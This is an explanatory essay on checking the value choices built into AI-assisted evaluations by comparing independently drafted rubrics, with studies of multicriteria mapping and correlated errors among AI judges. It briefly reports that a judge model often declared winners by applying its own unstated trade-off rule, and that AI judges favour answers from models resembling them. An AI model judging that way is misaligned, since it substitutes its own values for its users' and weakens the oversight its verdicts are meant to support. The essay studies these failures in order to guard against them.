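# Comparing independently drafted decompositions as a safeguard in AI-assisted evaluation

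## Value choices in the structure of an evaluation

Comparing independently drafted decompositions is a safeguard for evaluations that an AI system helps to carry out. A decomposition breaks an evaluation into sub-questions or criteria and gives a rule for combining the answers. Several drafters (people, groups or AI models) each write a complete decomposition of the same question without seeing one another's work, and someone compares the drafts before anyone relies on a result. The safeguard exists because a decomposition can settle questions of value before anyone has checked a fact. Two people who agree on all the facts about a proposal can still reach opposite verdicts (final answers, such as a score, a ranking or a yes or no) because they divided the question differently.

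### From a question to a score

AI-assisted evaluation now commonly uses a rubric when no program can check an answer. A rubric is a decomposition in the form of a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an output or an option. The idea comes from schools. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the spread of rubrics through the testing, training and safety work of language models. They do not count a single overall grade as a rubric, and they concentrate on two finer forms. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions of quality separately, while an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

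Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source framework that shows the usual machinery. An expert or a language model first writes the criteria and gives each a weight, which fixes how much of the final score that criterion controls. Software then passes the text under evaluation to an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs or options. It makes a separate call for every criterion, so that a good impression on one is less likely to color the next. With several judges the software repeats this for each of them and combines their votes. A formula then turns the answers into a score:

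$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric has five criteria with weights 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a report meets both criteria with weight 3 and one with weight 1. Its score is 7/10, or 0.7.

ResearcherBench, a test of AI research agents on which Rao and Callison-Burch tried their framework, applies the formula to 65 questions with a total of 931 criteria, weighted from 1 for something nice to have up to 3 for a core finding. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research agents on everyday and work tasks, takes its weights from human annotators and then averages the scores equally over all tasks. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), however, existing rubric-based judges typically give each of $K$ criteria the same weight, $1/K$. Whoever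 decides how many criteria each concern gets then also decides how much that concern counts.

### Five kinds of structuring choice

A structuring choice is a decision, made before anyone answers a sub-question, about what to ask, split, leave out, compare with or count. Five kinds are common.

The most direct value choice is to leave out a criterion. If a rubric for choosing a hospital site has no criterion for travel time, a remote site and a central one that are otherwise equal get the same score. Careful judging can't correct this, because an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that the rubric lacks, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *The Coverage Selection Gap*.

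Drafters also decide how finely to split a concern. If a school ranking has one criterion for teaching and four for sports facilities, all equally weighted, sports facilities get four-fifths of the total weight.

An evaluation also needs a baseline, the state of affairs with which it compares the option. A tutoring scheme whose pupils gain ten points looks excellent compared with no gain, but useless if pupils without tutors also gained ten points. The UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026*, uses "business as usual" as its benchmark. This includes whatever people, firms and public bodies would do anyway with their existing budgets, and the manual warns that it does not mean doing nothing. Analysts who overestimate the costs of business as usual make government action look better than it is.

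The horizon is the length of time over which effects count. Insulating a house may lose money over five years but save money over thirty. The Treasury manual prescribes 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing existing buildings and 10 for regulations. These conventions are sensible, but a drafter outside government has no equivalent conventions to follow.

A person, group or other being has standing in an evaluation if the evaluation counts its interests. A rule allowing a pesticide may pass if only farmers have standing but fail if beekeepers have it too. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts had paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. Their hard cases included foreigners, criminals, future generations and nonhuman entities. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit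 Analysis*, report that most government agencies still offer analysts only permissive or vague guidance on standing.

### Whether a neutral breakdown is possible

In *Making Intelligence*, first released in 2022, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that even a careful designer cannot make an AI benchmark purely technical and free of value choices. A benchmark combines test data with a measure of success, and researchers use it to compare AI systems.

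Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li start from what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling someone "open-minded", for example, describes how they tend to behave and also praises them. "Intelligent" works the same way, for people and for machines. Anyone measuring intelligence must first decide which abilities belong to it, and the facts alone do not settle that. Designers cannot avoid this decision by making a benchmark that covers everything, because there are far too many possible tasks. They have to select, and their selection depends on which abilities they want AI systems to have. The paper contrasts two language benchmarks. SuperGLUE averages eight tasks into one number meant to track general language understanding. HELM includes a task on detecting toxic text, and its designers openly present their selection as a choice about what matters to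 society.

A standard reply is to replace the loaded word with a statistical quantity, as psychologists have tried to do with IQ. Their candidate is *g*, the factor that accounts for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that *g* covers only the most general level at which performance varies. It doesn't settle which narrower abilities are worth testing, and those make up most of what benchmarks test. They make a similar point about the last step of an evaluation, where many results are combined into one ranking. They conclude that "there is no value-neutral path to benchmarks with leaderboards," because wanting a single number is already a preference, even when producing one is the right choice, for instance to simplify a decision.

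This argument is philosophical and does not measure how often such choices change a result. It applies fairly easily to other evaluations, whether of a bridge or a language model, because it requires only that someone select and weigh criteria. It does not establish that the choices always matter. If one option is at least as good as another on every criterion anyone might propose, and better on some, it wins under any set of positive weights. The choices can change which option wins when each is better on some criterion.

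### Why checking the answers does not reveal the choices

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a small example of how the choice of weights can decide which response wins. Two responses answer the question of how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Response B recommends a single option and stays within twelve words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four features, so each response indisputably meets two criteria and fails two. If the two criteria that A meets have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, which the rubric also permits, B wins by the same margin.

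A reversal occurs when a structuring choice changes the verdict while the factual answers stay the same, as happened here. The four answers are all correct, so an auditor who checked them would find no mistake.

Better judges do not remove the problem either. Pan and colleagues gave the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of responses in which each side had some advantage. They showed every pair in both orders and did not specify how to trade off the criteria. The model declared a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 153 of these its answers on the separate criteria were all correct. Yet in 119 cases, 29.8 percent of the 400, it declared a winner without stating any premise that would justify the preference. When told to withhold a verdict in such conflicts, it declared no winners, though the output format also changed, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. The model could evidently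 follow a rule for trade-offs, but when given none, it often applied its own without stating it. Because the researchers built the pairs to contain conflicts, the 29.8 percent figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

When human checkers work from the same rubric as an AI judge, their agreement with the judge does not show that the rubric is well designed. *IatroBench* (2026) measures harm from medical advice that a language model leaves out. One rubric for its AI judge contained a gating question that capped the omission harm score at 1 if the response offered "at least one concrete, actionable path forward given their stated constraints". A response could therefore leave out critical advice and still get a low harm score if it gave the user something to do. Doctors who applied this rubric mostly agreed with the AI judge, which is good evidence that the judge applied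 the rubric as written but no evidence that the rubric should have included the cap. *IatroBench* recommends scoring omissions against a checklist of critical actions, without the gating question.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls the general pattern "normative smuggling": a model substitutes its own value judgment for the user's, and the result appears to follow neutrally from the rubric. One of the paper's examples is an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that political traditions interpret differently. A judge model has to choose one interpretation to give a score, and the score does not show which others the model passed over.

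### Why a reader of one draft misses the alternatives

Readers who inspect the decomposition as well as the answers can object to a silly criterion or an inflated weight, but they will find it much harder to spot a missing criterion.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, and found people "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Something similar holds for AI reviewers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys and asked language models to find them. The models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Their explanation, which I find convincing, is that a reviewer can see an added item and challenge it, but has to think of a missing item first, just as the drafter did.

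The reviewers in that experiment were mostly small open models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so the ratio may be better for current systems. On the other hand, the list of concerns that might bear on a public decision is open-ended, unlike the finite set of correct entries in an answer key. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines AI-written clinical notes, which also lack a complete list to check against, and reports the same failure to notice omissions.

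Asking one drafter for a longer draft does little to find missing criteria. Karkehabadi and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for due diligence in company mergers and counted how many of the experts' criteria it recovered. Generating more output along the same lines of search raised coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points, while new lines of search, such as following one entity through all the documents, added 6 to 10 points. A language model did the matching with no human check, and the study compared search methods rather than drafters. Still, it suggests that searching in a different way helps find missing criteria.

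Baselines, horizons and standing are also easy to miss because they seldom look like choices. If a draft counts effects over ten years, nothing in it prompts the reader to consider sixty.

### The flood barrier

Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to build a flood barrier. These are the facts:

- The barrier costs 100 million.
- It prevents 6 million a year of flood damage in the town.
- It causes 1.6 million a year of damage downstream.
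- Repairs that the town has already paid for would prevent 2 million of the 6 million in any case.

Assume that everyone accepts these figures. What must someone still decide before there is an answer?

Whoever drafts the decomposition has to decide whether the barrier gets credit for the whole 6 million or only for the part that the repairs would not prevent. They also have to decide whether effects on people downstream count, how many years to include, and whether a million of damage avoided in the fortieth year is worth as much as a million avoided in the first. The draft can include or leave out any concerns that have no figure attached, such as deaths, wildlife or the view of the river. If the AI system uses a rubric, it also matters whether damage to homes and damage to shops are one criterion or two.

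Official guidance settles some of this. Under the Treasury manual, the repairs would be part of business as usual and a barrier would have a 60-year horizon. The manual is less strict about standing. It counts all UK residents in principle, but gives those responsible for a local proposal discretion over how to treat effects on other places. Dobes, in *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, finds almost nothing in the literature on standing below the national level, and prefers a national perspective as the default. A town council might well disagree, since the town's taxpayers would be paying.

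### Three safeguards

Comparing separate drafts can reveal a concern that a single drafter never considered, as when one draft of the barrier question mentions the people downstream and another does not. Sensitivity analysis recomputes the verdict while changing one or more assumptions. It can show which choices the verdict depends on, which a comparison of drafts cannot do by itself, but it can vary only the assumptions that somebody has thought of. Disclosure for approval means listing the choices and asking people to accept or reject them. It can show whether the people concerned accept a choice, which neither of the other methods can establish. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a modest version of the disclosure step, a standard record of how the users of an AI judge chose their criteria and what those criteria fail to capture. Even if five drafters all leave out the people downstream, and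 including them would not change the verdict, the town could still owe its neighbors a hearing.

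## Producing the drafts separately

A comparison of drafts is informative only if the drafters made their own choices. If three drafts of the flood barrier question all ignore the people downstream because the instructions spoke only of the town, the town in effect has one draft. The drafting procedure guards against this in five steps:

1. Write a brief that states the question without suggesting criteria.
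2. Choose the drafters.
3. Keep them from seeing one another's work and the options' scores.
4. Have each drafter state criteria, weights, baseline, horizon and standing, with reasons.
5. Fix the drafts, so that nobody can change them, before scoring starts.

Most of these steps have a precedent in multicriteria mapping, an interview method for comparing how people with different views appraise the same options. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed it in the late 1990s, and *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Stirling and Coburn, 2014) explains how to run it.

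### From the brief to the fixed drafts

"Does the barrier prevent enough flood damage to justify its cost?" is a bad brief because it already includes two criteria. "Should the town build the barrier?" leaves the criteria open but still treats the barrier as the only option worth discussing. Stirling and Coburn recommend asking about a broad aim that all sides share, such as how a city can manage its waste more sustainably, in words that no side would call biased. Their software lets researchers supply starter criteria, but Stirling and Coburn advise against doing so because these may steer participants, even though participants can delete them. If an interviewee is stuck, the interviewer first asks what would make the options better or worse. The interviewer suggests criteria only as a last resort, in terms as broad as "cost" or "public health".

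Everything in an AI drafter's prompt is part of its brief, so an old rubric, a sample answer or a stray note about the council's priorities can suggest criteria.

The choice of drafters limits what the comparison can find. Stirling and Coburn look for the widest possible range of views in the debate and ask each candidate who is missing. They also suggest checking the list against the likely winners and losers under each option. For the flood barrier, that check identifies the people downstream. A council that skipped this check and asked five of its own engineers might get five similar drafts and mistake them for a consensus.

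Agreement between drafts is hard to interpret when the drafters have talked to one another first. Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026), in *Practitioner Voices Summit*, describe a two-day meeting in June 2025 at which 61 American mathematics educators worked out how to judge AI tools for their classrooms. The researchers collected personal rubrics from 55 of them, with two to six criteria each and 211 in all. The teachers did not draft these rubrics independently. On the first day, small groups tried out ChatGPT and made shared charts of criteria. The next morning, the organizers showed everyone the patterns in the first day's choices. The teachers then drafted for ten minutes, showed the result to a partner and revised it, and eight of them wrote in groups. The most common concern, whether a tool is trustworthy and open about its sources, appears in 27 of the 55 rubrics. Because the teachers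 had already shared ideas, we can't tell how many of those 27 would have thought of it alone.

The organizers wanted the discussion to help teachers think, and it did. One teacher said that on her own she would have finished her rubric "in .6 seconds flat", and that the conversation widened what her group was evaluating. Another complained that a word problem from ChatGPT used made-up figures. When colleagues pressed him, he said more exactly that the tool should give real sources without repeated prompting. Discussion clearly improves drafts, but it should come after each drafter has filed a first version. The same applies to AI drafters, because AI agents can also converge after seeing finished reports.

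Drafters should not know how the options score either. Someone who wants the barrier and knows that it does badly on wildlife can give wildlife a low weight, perhaps without noticing the motive. In multicriteria mapping, by contrast, participants score the options before they weight the criteria, with good reason, because a weight makes sense only in relation to a range. The claim that wildlife matters more than cost means little until one knows how much wildlife and how much money is at stake. Drafters who have not seen the scores can state the range they have in mind, for example "30 percent for wildlife, if the worst option destroys the marsh and the best leaves it untouched". Whoever scores the options later has to use the same range, so that an option that destroys half the marsh loses about half of those points.

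The fourth step is mostly giving drafters a complete form. If the form has no line for the time horizon, many drafts will probably leave it out, and whoever compares them cannot tell whether the drafters all assumed ten years or never thought about it.

Written reasons are especially useful for weights. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined rubrics that human experts had written for two AI benchmarks. For each task, a language model simulated a panel of five specialists and judged which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the experts had given more weight to criteria that the panel considered less essential. Some of these weights may be mistakes, and others may reflect something the experts knew that the simulated panel did not. Without written reasons, an outsider cannot tell which are which.

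If drafts can be revised during scoring, a drafter who dislikes the emerging verdict can change a weight and call it a correction. Stirling and Coburn accept that risk by letting participants return to any earlier stage after seeing the ranking. In their method, an interviewer who suspects a tactical change should record the participant's reasons but not intervene. This suits an interview meant to produce a picture the participant recognizes as their own, but it works less well as a safeguard because drafters can work backwards from the answer they want. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original draft, accept later revisions with reasons attached, and compute the verdict with both versions.

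### Multicriteria mapping

An interview has four stages and usually takes two to three hours.

In the first stage, participants look at the options. The researchers define a set of core options, typically seven, that everyone must appraise so that the results are comparable. Participants can add as many others as they like.

Next they set their own criteria. Stirling and Coburn suggest starting with four to six and put the practical limit at about twelve, beyond which scoring becomes exhausting. Each criterion applies to every option, so nobody can favor an option by exempting it from a criterion it would score badly on. Participants can also declare a "principle", which works as a veto. If a resident holds that the town must never flood its neighbors, an option that does so is ruled out, however well it performs otherwise. Most rubrics can't express this, because in a weighted sum enough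 successes can outweigh any failure.

In the third stage the participant gives each option two scores on each criterion, one under pessimistic assumptions and one under optimistic assumptions, and explains what the difference depends on. Weights come last. They express how much the gap between the best and worst option on one criterion matters compared with the gap on another. In simplified form, the overall performance of option $o$ is then a range between two weighted sums:

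$$R_o^{\text{low}} = \sum_i w_i\, s_{io}^{\text{low}}, \qquad R_o^{\text{high}} = \sum_i w_i\, s_{io}^{\text{high}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, the weights sum to 1, and $s_{io}$ is the score of option $o$ on criterion $i$.

Suppose a resident and a shop owner compare the flood barrier with restoring a marsh upstream. They agree that, out of 100, the barrier scores 70 to 90 for safety and 10 to 30 for landscape, while the marsh scores 30 to 80 for safety and 80 to 90 for landscape. The resident gives safety a weight of 0.6 and landscape 0.4. The barrier then totals 46 to 66 and the marsh 50 to 84, so the resident leans towards the marsh. The shop owner gives safety 0.9 and landscape 0.1, which puts the barrier at 64 to 84 and the marsh at 35 to 81.

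Averaging the two people's results gives midpoints of 65 for the barrier and 62.5 for the marsh, which looks like a near tie even though each person clearly prefers a different option. This is why multicriteria mapping keeps the results apart. According to the STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes*, it presents them as maps of how the appraisal changes with the point of view and does not automatically average them. Stirling and Coburn's software can combine scores across participants, but they warn that using the method just to produce one final view defeats its purpose.

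Participants are free to make their own judgements, but according to the University of Sussex's online guide *Multi Criteria Mapping*, they have to justify both scores and weights with the evidence they consider relevant.

### The oilseed rape study

*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) describes a trial of the method on genetically modified (GM) oilseed rape in 1998 and 1999, when Britain was arguing fiercely about GM food. Unilever, a food company, paid for the work, while Sue Mayer came from GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about genetic modification. The twelve participants were prominent figures on all sides of the debate, from government, universities, industry and campaign groups.

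All the participants appraised six ways of growing the crop: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three policies. They added 18 more and defined 117 criteria, almost ten each. Every participant, including those from government and industry, had at least one criterion that the official approval process did not cover.

Participants ranked the options differently, but they did not divide as neatly into supporters and opponents of GM crops as the public dispute suggested. Organic farming tended to do best overall across perspectives, with some dissent, and many participants rated it clearly above the GM options on environmental criteria. One participant from the biotechnology industry ranked it level with any GM option, while one opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM strategies at their best might match some of the alternatives at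 their worst. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, which were government policy at the time, to statutory ones.

The most useful finding for anyone comparing decompositions is that participants disagreed mainly over which issues to include, how to frame and prioritize them, and how to measure performance. Different weights explained only part of the disagreement, and different views of the technical uncertainties were not the main cause. A sensitivity analysis that took one participant's criteria and varied only the weights would have missed much of the disagreement.

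However, the study does not isolate the effect of structure. Participants also supplied their own scores, so a difference between two rankings may partly reflect different beliefs about the facts, in which case it would not count as a reversal. All twelve participants were specialists, and a wider public might have raised other issues. Researchers have since used the method on energy, obesity and organ transplants, among other subjects. The 2024 article *Agricultural innovations for sustainability* applied it to rice seeds in the Indian state of Odisha.

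### Multi-Role Rubric Generation

Interviewing a dozen people is impractical when an AI system has to finish an evaluation in minutes. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a related but much faster procedure called Multi-Role Rubric Generation, in which a single language model writes all the drafts.

They start from the premise that a model acting as a general evaluator tends to overlook whole dimensions of quality. One of their examples is a request to analyze the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The general evaluator's rubric gives the most weight to listing all the companies, while the rubric from several roles gives the most weight to admitting that nobody can cover them all in one answer. A response that does well on one rubric is likely to do badly on the other.

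The method prompts the model separately in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each prompt describes the role's concerns at length. The user, for instance, relies on AI all day for serious work and resents having to check its answers. In each role, the model sees the question and one sample response, then writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria, weighted 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue and 1 for polish. Software then pools the criteria, and an AI judge applies them with the usual weighted formula.

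Pooling removes a criterion only if its wording exactly matches an earlier one, and keeps the earlier one's weight. Criteria that mean the same thing in different words all stay. The NASDAQ rubric, for example, has one criterion for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and another for acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. Each has weight 3, so 6 of the 25 points reward nearly the same virtue. Fu and colleagues defend this repetition by arguing that a concern raised in several roles is probably important. That would be more persuasive if the roles were different people, but one model plays all five, so the repetition may just reflect the model's habits.

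The method beat the strongest of three other ways of writing rubrics in all 15 combinations of five open models and three benchmarks, by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points. The benchmarks test whether a judge picks better responses over worse ones.

Fu and colleagues used the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, to test whether the roles helped or merely made the rubrics longer. As a control, they had it write five rubrics as a general evaluator and pooled them in the same way.

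| Rubric (Qwen2.5-3B) | Accuracy on RewardBench-2 | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One general evaluator, one run | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Educator alone, the best single role | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| One general evaluator, five runs pooled | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles, near-duplicates merged by the model | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| Five roles pooled | 51.2% | 55.1% |

About a third of the improvement comes from using five runs instead of one, and the rest comes from the roles. No single role explains the gain, since each role on its own did worse than the general evaluator on RewardBench-2. Leaving out one of the five roles usually made only a moderate difference, and the best single role varied from model to model.

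The control is useful but limited, because it covers only one small, weak model. Judging in JudgeBench means choosing between two responses, so 40.9 percent is worse than guessing, probably because the benchmark counts ties as failures. If so, a rubric with more distinct criteria raises the score somewhat just by producing fewer ties, whatever the criteria are about.

A larger problem for the present purpose is that these benchmarks don't test whether a rubric reveals disagreement. JudgeBench pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one, and most of RewardBench-2 also concerns facts, mathematics, following instructions and the like. PPE combines questions of that kind with people's votes between chatbot answers, and a rubric does well on the votes if it predicts what most voters preferred. Suppose that 70 percent of voters like short answers and 30 percent want full explanations. A rubric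 that rewards brevity will score well, and one that also gives weight to the minority's concern may score worse, although only the second would show a reader that people disagree. The method also merges all the roles into one number at the end, a step that multicriteria mapping deliberately omits. To use the method as a safeguard, one would keep the five rubrics separate and look at where their verdicts differ.

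### What each source of drafts can reveal

Running one model repeatedly reveals concerns that it lists in only some drafts, but not concerns that it never lists. If the model always counts only the losses of people inside the town boundary, all the drafts from twenty runs will leave out the people downstream.

Giving the model roles can bring out things that it knows but doesn't mention by default, as the NASDAQ example suggests. But the five roles that Fu and colleagues chose all concern whether an answer serves the person who asked, and none represents a third party whom the answer might harm. Fu and colleagues name the fixed list as a limitation, since a coding task and a moral question call for different experts. For the flood barrier, one could add a downstream farmer. The model would then write what it has learned that farmers tend to care about, which might well include lost harvests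 but probably not the one access road that floods first. Choosing the roles also means choosing who has standing, because a group without a role gets no draft.

Drafting with different models can expose habits that one developer's training has instilled, such as adding a legal compliance criterion to everything. This helps less when the models tend to omit the same things. The experiments by Fu and colleagues on picking better responses don't show how much it helps, because each used a single model to write the rubrics.

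People with different stakes are the best at spotting omissions about standing, local circumstances and vetoes, because they know what they stand to lose. In the oilseed rape study, the 18 extra strategies came from participants who found the researchers' list too narrow. The teachers' rubrics show how much individuals vary even within one profession. If a school picked three of the 55 rubrics at random, the chance that none of them mentioned trustworthiness would be about 1 in 8. The chance that none mentioned the teacher's control over the tool, which appears in eight rubrics, would be 62 percent, or 44 percent if the school picked five. A few human drafters are therefore enough to catch common concerns but quite likely to miss rarer ones.

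People also leave out what they take for granted. Privacy appears in just one of the 55 rubrics. Demszky and colleagues think the teachers assumed that their school districts had already dealt with it. That is plausible, but a district official who relied on those rubrics would have found almost nothing about privacy. A parent might well have listed it, as might a language model with a generic prompt. People also can't represent interests that none of them has thought about, such as those of residents who will move to the floodplain in thirty years. These gaps are a good reason to mix human and AI drafters.

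The mix works only if the human drafters write their own drafts. If they all start by editing a first version from the same chatbot, the town may believe it has consulted five groups when the drafts come mostly from one model.

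## How independent the drafters are

Two drafters are independent if knowing what one got wrong or left out does not help you predict what the other did. Drafters who never see one another's work may still not be independent, because they can learn from the same sources. Language models from rival companies learn from many of the same books and web pages, and engineers who have never met may have studied the same textbook. If all five of a town's drafts ignore the people downstream, you cannot tell from the drafts alone whether downstream damage is unimportant or all five drafters learned from material that seldom mentions it.

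### The effective number of drafters

The effective number of drafters is the number of fully independent drafters that a group with overlapping errors is worth. To derive it, suppose that $k$ drafters each put a number on the same thing and the town takes the average. Each number contains an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and $r$ is the average correlation between two drafters' errors. The variance of the average error combines $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each of which is $r\sigma^2$ on average:

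$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr)$$

With $n$ independent drafters, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive the formula this way for AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. The formula goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s.

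| Drafters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The bottom row gives $1/r$, the limit of the effective number as the group grows. At a correlation of 0.4, a thousand drafters are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

### Nine AI judges worth about two

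Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had already labeled every pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

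$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, multiplying their nine error rates would give an expected number of about 0.04. Some pairs are harder than others, which raises that figure, but Kohli still puts it below one. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and on 29 of these the shared label was wrong.

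The result held on two similar datasets, which gave effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48, and rewording the prompt hardly changed it. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the number to 1.94. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. This suggests that the models' shared errors were not limited to pairs that divided people, where "wrong" just means siding with a minority.

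### Why the average correlation is not enough

The formula describes how much averaging helps, but a comparison of drafts needs only one drafter to mention a concern. It fails when every drafter misses the same concern, and the average correlation does not determine how often that happens.

Suppose that four concerns matter for the flood barrier: cost, safety, wildlife and the people downstream. Three drafters each miss two of them.

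| Drafter | Misses in group 1 | Misses in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Downstream, cost | Cost, safety |
| B | Downstream, safety | Safety, wildlife |
| C | Downstream, wildlife | Cost, wildlife |

In both groups, any two drafters share exactly one missed concern. This is the overlap expected by chance when each drafter misses half the list, so the correlation is zero and the effective number of drafters is three. But no one in the first group mentions the people downstream, while the drafters in the second group together cover every concern.

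Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures it using 67 models from 21 providers. Of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted only 2.3 percent. The exact ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain, because 17 is a small count and a mistake in the answer key would look like a shared failure. Still, the effective number can make a group of drafters look safer than it is.

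### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

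$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would. The measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by capability and compared models from different developers within each band. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

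They also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a town asks a language model to compare the drafts, the model may therefore be too lenient on drafts that resemble what it would write.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, it was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a second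 model can't catch the first one's mistake if it makes the same mistake, whatever the reason.

Two models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger group of models and 2.2 points in the smaller one. In the smaller group, shared wrong answers were also about 5.5 points more common when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, more than twice the effect of a shared developer.

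Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to the kind of judgment an evaluation needs. The gaps between the models' ratings and a human's had a correlation of roughly 0.65 across models. Part of that correlation may come from noise in the human ratings, because Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the ratings used as a reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

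### Detecting errors that everyone shares

If five AI judges all give the barrier a score of 80, it may deserve 80, or it may deserve 60 and all five may have scored it 20 points too high. The scores are identical either way, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that finding a shared error takes outside evidence or an extra assumption.

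In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use logic to find some of these errors without an answer key. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, each has made at least one mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

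The tests covered 15 open models and five datasets. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the check could prove only 2 to 11 percent false. It would do even worse with omissions, because a model that leaves out the people downstream both when asked whether to build the barrier and when asked whether to reject it hasn't contradicted itself.

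The most relevant study for omissions is an accounting paper, *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026). Four open models searched 15,600 annual reports of American companies for numerical conditions on their loans, such as a maximum debt ratio. All four read the same preselected passages with the same prompt. Gun then changed one shared rule, which set whether attached loan documents also counted. The share of reports each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but the disagreement rate between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

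Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. They found such a condition in about one in twenty of the reports that all four models had marked as having none. Gun traced all 16 misses in the sample to the shared rules, such as which passages the software had selected or which kinds of clause the prompt had asked for, and none to the models simply overlooking a clause in front of them. This is good evidence that a shared brief can cause shared omissions, though the readers were also language models and may have missed things themselves.

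Newer models and differently built ones also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifiers that return only probabilities with three ordinary language models that reason before answering, all applying the same rubrics. On the first classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they were independent. For the second classifier, the figures were 87 and 48 percent.

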